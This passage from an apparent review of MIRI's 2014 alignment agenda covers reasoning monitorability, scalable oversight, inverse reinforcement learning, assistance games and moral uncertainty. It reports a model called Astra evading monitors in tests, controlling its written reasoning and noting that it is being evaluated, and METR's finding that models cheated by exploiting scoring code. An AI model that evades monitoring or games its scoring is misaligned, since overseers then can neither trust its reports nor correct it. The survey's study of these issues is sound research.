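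Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter and more often almost empty. The difference mostly disappeared for longer reasoning, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the change. Astra's actions, however, were more revealing than Sol's.

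OpenAI also found that Astra could do much more without writing any reasoning, and that it had more control over its written reasoning. Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and was still investigating the cause.

OpenAI noted that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade them. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and said that Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. But written reasoning also helps people interpret such good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that at one setting Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour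 was not substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo might not have known to discount the result if Astra had written less.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", as *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports. OpenAI named confessions and monitoring of a model's internal activity as possible alternatives.

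### Verdict

Robust human imitation is *solved for idealized agents*. Cohen and colleagues' imitator learns to act as its demonstrator would, with high probability, if the demonstrator's policy is among its models. But for any broad class of behaviour, it has to compare an impractically large number of models. The problem has been *absorbed into machine learning*, where developers first train systems to imitate people and then reward them for doing better than those people.

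Informed oversight is *partly answered*. Debate and spot checks let a weak judge oversee a stronger system on tasks with the right structure, and confession training gives a model a reason to report its own faults where someone can check them. No method ensures that an overseer learns of a fault that neither the overseer nor a competing system can detect. This problem too has been *absorbed into machine learning*, where it is called scalable oversight.

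## Learning human values and deciding under moral uncertainty

An overseer judges a system's work one piece at a time, but a system that had learned what its overseers want could apply that knowledge to work nobody checks. Soares and Fallenstein thought a system would have to learn human goals because, even for simple tasks, people can't write out everything they intend in a form a machine can use. They compared this to recognizing cats in pictures, which a system can learn to do although nobody can write down the rule.

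They also warned that a system could work out exactly what its designers meant and have no motive to do it, just as people understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

The question in the box on operator modeling is how to model an operator in a way that meets two conditions:

- It is possible to extract the operator's preferences from the model.
- The model can eventually become arbitrarily accurate, and can represent the operator as part of the larger world.

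Meeting both requirements at once is hard. A crude model might contain an explicit list of goals, which is easy to extract, while a perfect model might simulate the operator's brain, where no neuron is labeled "goal". A method that reads preferences from the crude model has to keep working as the model improves.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Soares and Fallenstein considered *inverse reinforcement learning* a good start. This method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

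The simplest version assumes that people always choose the best option. A common later version assumes *noisy rationality*, in which better options are only more likely:

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ_b exp(V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the person. If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the method infers that tea is worth 1 unit more, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a smoker who wants to quit gives in 73% of the time, the method assigns smoking a value 1 unit higher than abstaining, and further observation only strengthens that conclusion. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Their approach works only for biases that the designers thought to include.

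### Why behaviour doesn't settle preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a system could work out people's biases for itself. They described a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. They assumed that the system already knew what the person would do in every situation, so more data couldn't help.

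Consider someone who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when the sun shines.

| Weather | Action | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take the umbrella | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Sun | Take the umbrella | 0 | 0 |
| Sun | Leave it | 1 | −1 |

A rational person with reward R picks the action with the higher reward, so they take the umbrella in the rain and leave it in the sun. An anti-rational person with reward −R picks the action with the lower reward, which is the same action. Someone with no preferences could also do the same purely from habit. But a machine that settled on the anti-rational explanation would try to help by taking the umbrella away whenever it rained.

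Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The usual remedy is to favour simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that favouring simplicity doesn't solve this problem.

1. Given any planner and reward that explain the behaviour, a short program can calculate the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, another short program can construct the explanation from habit, or one in which the person perfectly maximizes a reward for doing whatever they in fact do.
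3. These useless explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation possible.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the true one.

This holds for any reasonable programming language, although it fails in some contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, since it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the true explanation takes 1,000 bits more, Solomonoff's prior makes it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable. No observation can change these odds, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

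Much of the argument depends on the conjecture. If the only rival were the anti-rational explanation, and it took 10 more bits to describe than the true one, the prior would still favour the true explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But nothing guarantees that the true explanation is the shorter one.

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about likely preferences and reasonable behaviour that don't come from observation alone. An AI system that asks people what they want still needs such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the system has to decide when to believe it.

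The assumptions don't have to be perfect, but it is unclear how accurate they must be. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a small, specially chosen error in a model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. But in 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that even mild errors in the standard models can lead to very wrong rewards.

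### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person who may not know they are being watched. In an assistance game, such as the off-switch game, the system and the person act together and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. The system therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the system has to plan while it is uncertain about its goal. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant had to help build a house without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earned one point, and doing so incorrectly lost one.

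A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the rewards and the person's actions, and used those predictions to search through possible plans. They tested the assistants, paired with a simulated builder, on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

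| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard algorithm, after tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

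This is good evidence that assistance games can work with many possible goals. It is weaker evidence about learning human values, because the researchers had already defined a goal as an arrangement of blocks and supplied a collection of typical houses and a model of how people build. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and they are much easier to provide for houses than for a person's whole life.

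Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated games. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, then the assistant sees that action and responds. The methods guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over a million rounds is about 32,000, an average of 3% of the maximum reward per round. If the person and the assistant start with a shared code for interpreting the person's actions, the shortfall drops to about 1,000.

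Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But in their model, the assistant observes the reward after every round, and the person has to follow a prescribed algorithm. The theorem therefore shows how two cooperative partners can learn to coordinate, but not how to interpret an ordinary person whose satisfaction nobody can measure.

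### Whether language models have answered the question

Language models learn a lot about what people want just by predicting text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and people could read its judgments. Developers could therefore ask such a model to evaluate outcomes and use its answers as an approximate human value function.

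Barnett claimed that MIRI had described two difficulties, specifying human values and making a system pursue them, and that the first now looked easier. He quoted Soares's warning that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a talk in which Soares used a Mickey Mouse story as a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the story, Mickey tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

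Yudkowsky replied that MIRI's argument had always been about getting human values into a system's preferences. He said the complexity of those values makes this harder, even if the system can predict human judgments perfectly. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't solve the main problem. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good at language so early, but denied that their case had depended on AI being bad at it.

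Soares objected that human-level skill at answering moral questions is not enough to identify goals that a powerful system can safely maximize. Gao and colleagues' experiments on reward models support this concern.

Barnett has the better case on the first condition in the box. A model that gives sensible answers about ordinary outcomes extracts preferences in some form, which no system could do in 2014. But the agenda already said that a system smart enough to figure out the intended goals would not be sufficient, so MIRI was making Yudkowsky's distinction before GPT-4.

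Later experiments show that the distinction matters in practice. METR reported in June 2025 that leading models sometimes cheated on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring code, although they indicated, when asked, that users would not want this. The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

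More hopefully, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour after such training. This suggests that training can draw on a general idea of good conduct that a model already has, as one would expect from Barnett's argument. It doesn't show that the improved behaviour would survive strong optimization.

Part of the dispute is about what "human values" means. Barnett mainly meant the judgments that ordinary people make, while Soares meant what is worth pursuing on a huge scale, which people would have to think about much more carefully. Even a perfect model of an operator's present opinions wouldn't resolve moral questions that the operator can't answer.

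### Acting on uncertain moral beliefs

In their box on normative uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein ask what one ought to do when uncertain about what one ought to do, and what norms govern uncertainty about normative claims. This uncertainty can remain when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that ethicists often discuss cases in which the agent knows exactly what each action will do, such as whether to turn a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People still disagree about the right choice in such cases.

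One proposal is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory recommends an option. The decision maker averages it over theories, weighted by how probable each theory seems:

EC(a) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · Vᵢ(a)

For example, someone choosing dinner might think there is a 30% chance that eating animals is seriously wrong and a 70% chance that only the diner's pleasure matters.

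| Dinner | Eating animals is wrong (30%) | Only pleasure matters (70%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | −100 | 5 | −26.5 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diner should choose vegetables, even though the more probable theory favours meat. Under a rival view, "my favourite theory", the diner should follow the most probable theory and eat the meat.

The calculation assumes that the two theories measure value on the same scale. If the first theory's numbers were a hundred times smaller, it would still rank vegetables above meat, but meat would now have the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 3.2. The theories may not determine which scale is right. Inverse reinforcement learning also leaves the scale of a reward undetermined. This is harmless when there is only one reward to maximize, but the scale can change the outcome when someone adds up values from different theories.

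One response is to rescale each theory so that its values vary equally across the options. If the two dinners are the only options, the gap between them becomes the same size under both theories, so the diner follows the more probable theory and eats meat. Adding other options can change the result. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposed using the theories' content, including the reasons behind their value judgments, to decide how to compare them. This is more principled than a statistical rule, but it helps less when two theories share few of those reasons.

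Some theories don't provide numbers. If a theory absolutely forbids an action, treating the action as infinitely bad lets even a one-in-a-billion chance that the theory is true override everything else. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord therefore argued in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the right rule depends on what information the theories provide. They used expected choiceworthiness when theories are comparable, and a voting method when theories only rank the options.

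### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom, drawing on work with Ord, suggested in 2009 imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the dinner example, 30 delegates would oppose eating meat and 70 would support it.

Under ordinary majority rule, the 70 delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore had the delegates negotiate as if an option with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes would actually win. The majority might then give up meat in return for the minority's votes on something the majority cares about more, such as how much of the diner's income to spend on entertainment. The delegates can bargain without putting their theories on a common scale, because each delegate compares outcomes only by its own theory.

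Such a parliament's decisions are hard to predict unless we specify how the delegates bargain. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt used bargaining theory to develop a precise version. They found it somewhat less vulnerable to improbable theories with enormous stakes than maximizing expected choiceworthiness is, but they tentatively preferred the latter overall.

Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach. They have argued that what a person ought to do doesn't depend on the person's uncertainty about morality. On this view, if eating meat is wrong, the diner shouldn't eat it, however unlikely they think it is to be wrong. This avoids the problem of comparing theories, but it gives the diner no way to use their uncertainty to decide. Those who want a rule may face a regress, because they may also be uncertain whether to maximize expected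 choiceworthiness, follow their favourite theory or consult a parliament.

Even someone who accepts a rule for deciding under moral uncertainty may not get clear practical advice from it. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argued that philosophers had oversimplified the practical implications of moral uncertainty. Moral issues affect one another, and people can reasonably compare theories in different ways, so a small chance that eating meat is wrong doesn't by itself establish a duty to avoid it.

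The agenda also mentions Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that a system could try to work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. This avoids choosing a moral theory in advance, but the system would still need to distinguish the operators' considered values from their mistakes, and it couldn't do so from their behaviour alone. The operators might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they considered the arguments.

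### Verdict

Operator modeling is *partly answered*. Assistance games show how a system can learn a person's goal when someone supplies a good model of human behaviour and a suitable set of possible goals. Language models can also describe many ordinary preferences. No method reliably extracts a person's preferences from a model of that person that keeps becoming more accurate. The problem has largely been *absorbed into machine learning*, where developers train models on human judgments and usually don't try to separate people's preferences from their errors.

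The problem of normative uncertainty is *open*. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives a definite answer when moral theories share a scale, but philosophers still dispute whether that answer is right. Work on the problem has *continued*, mostly in moral philosophy.
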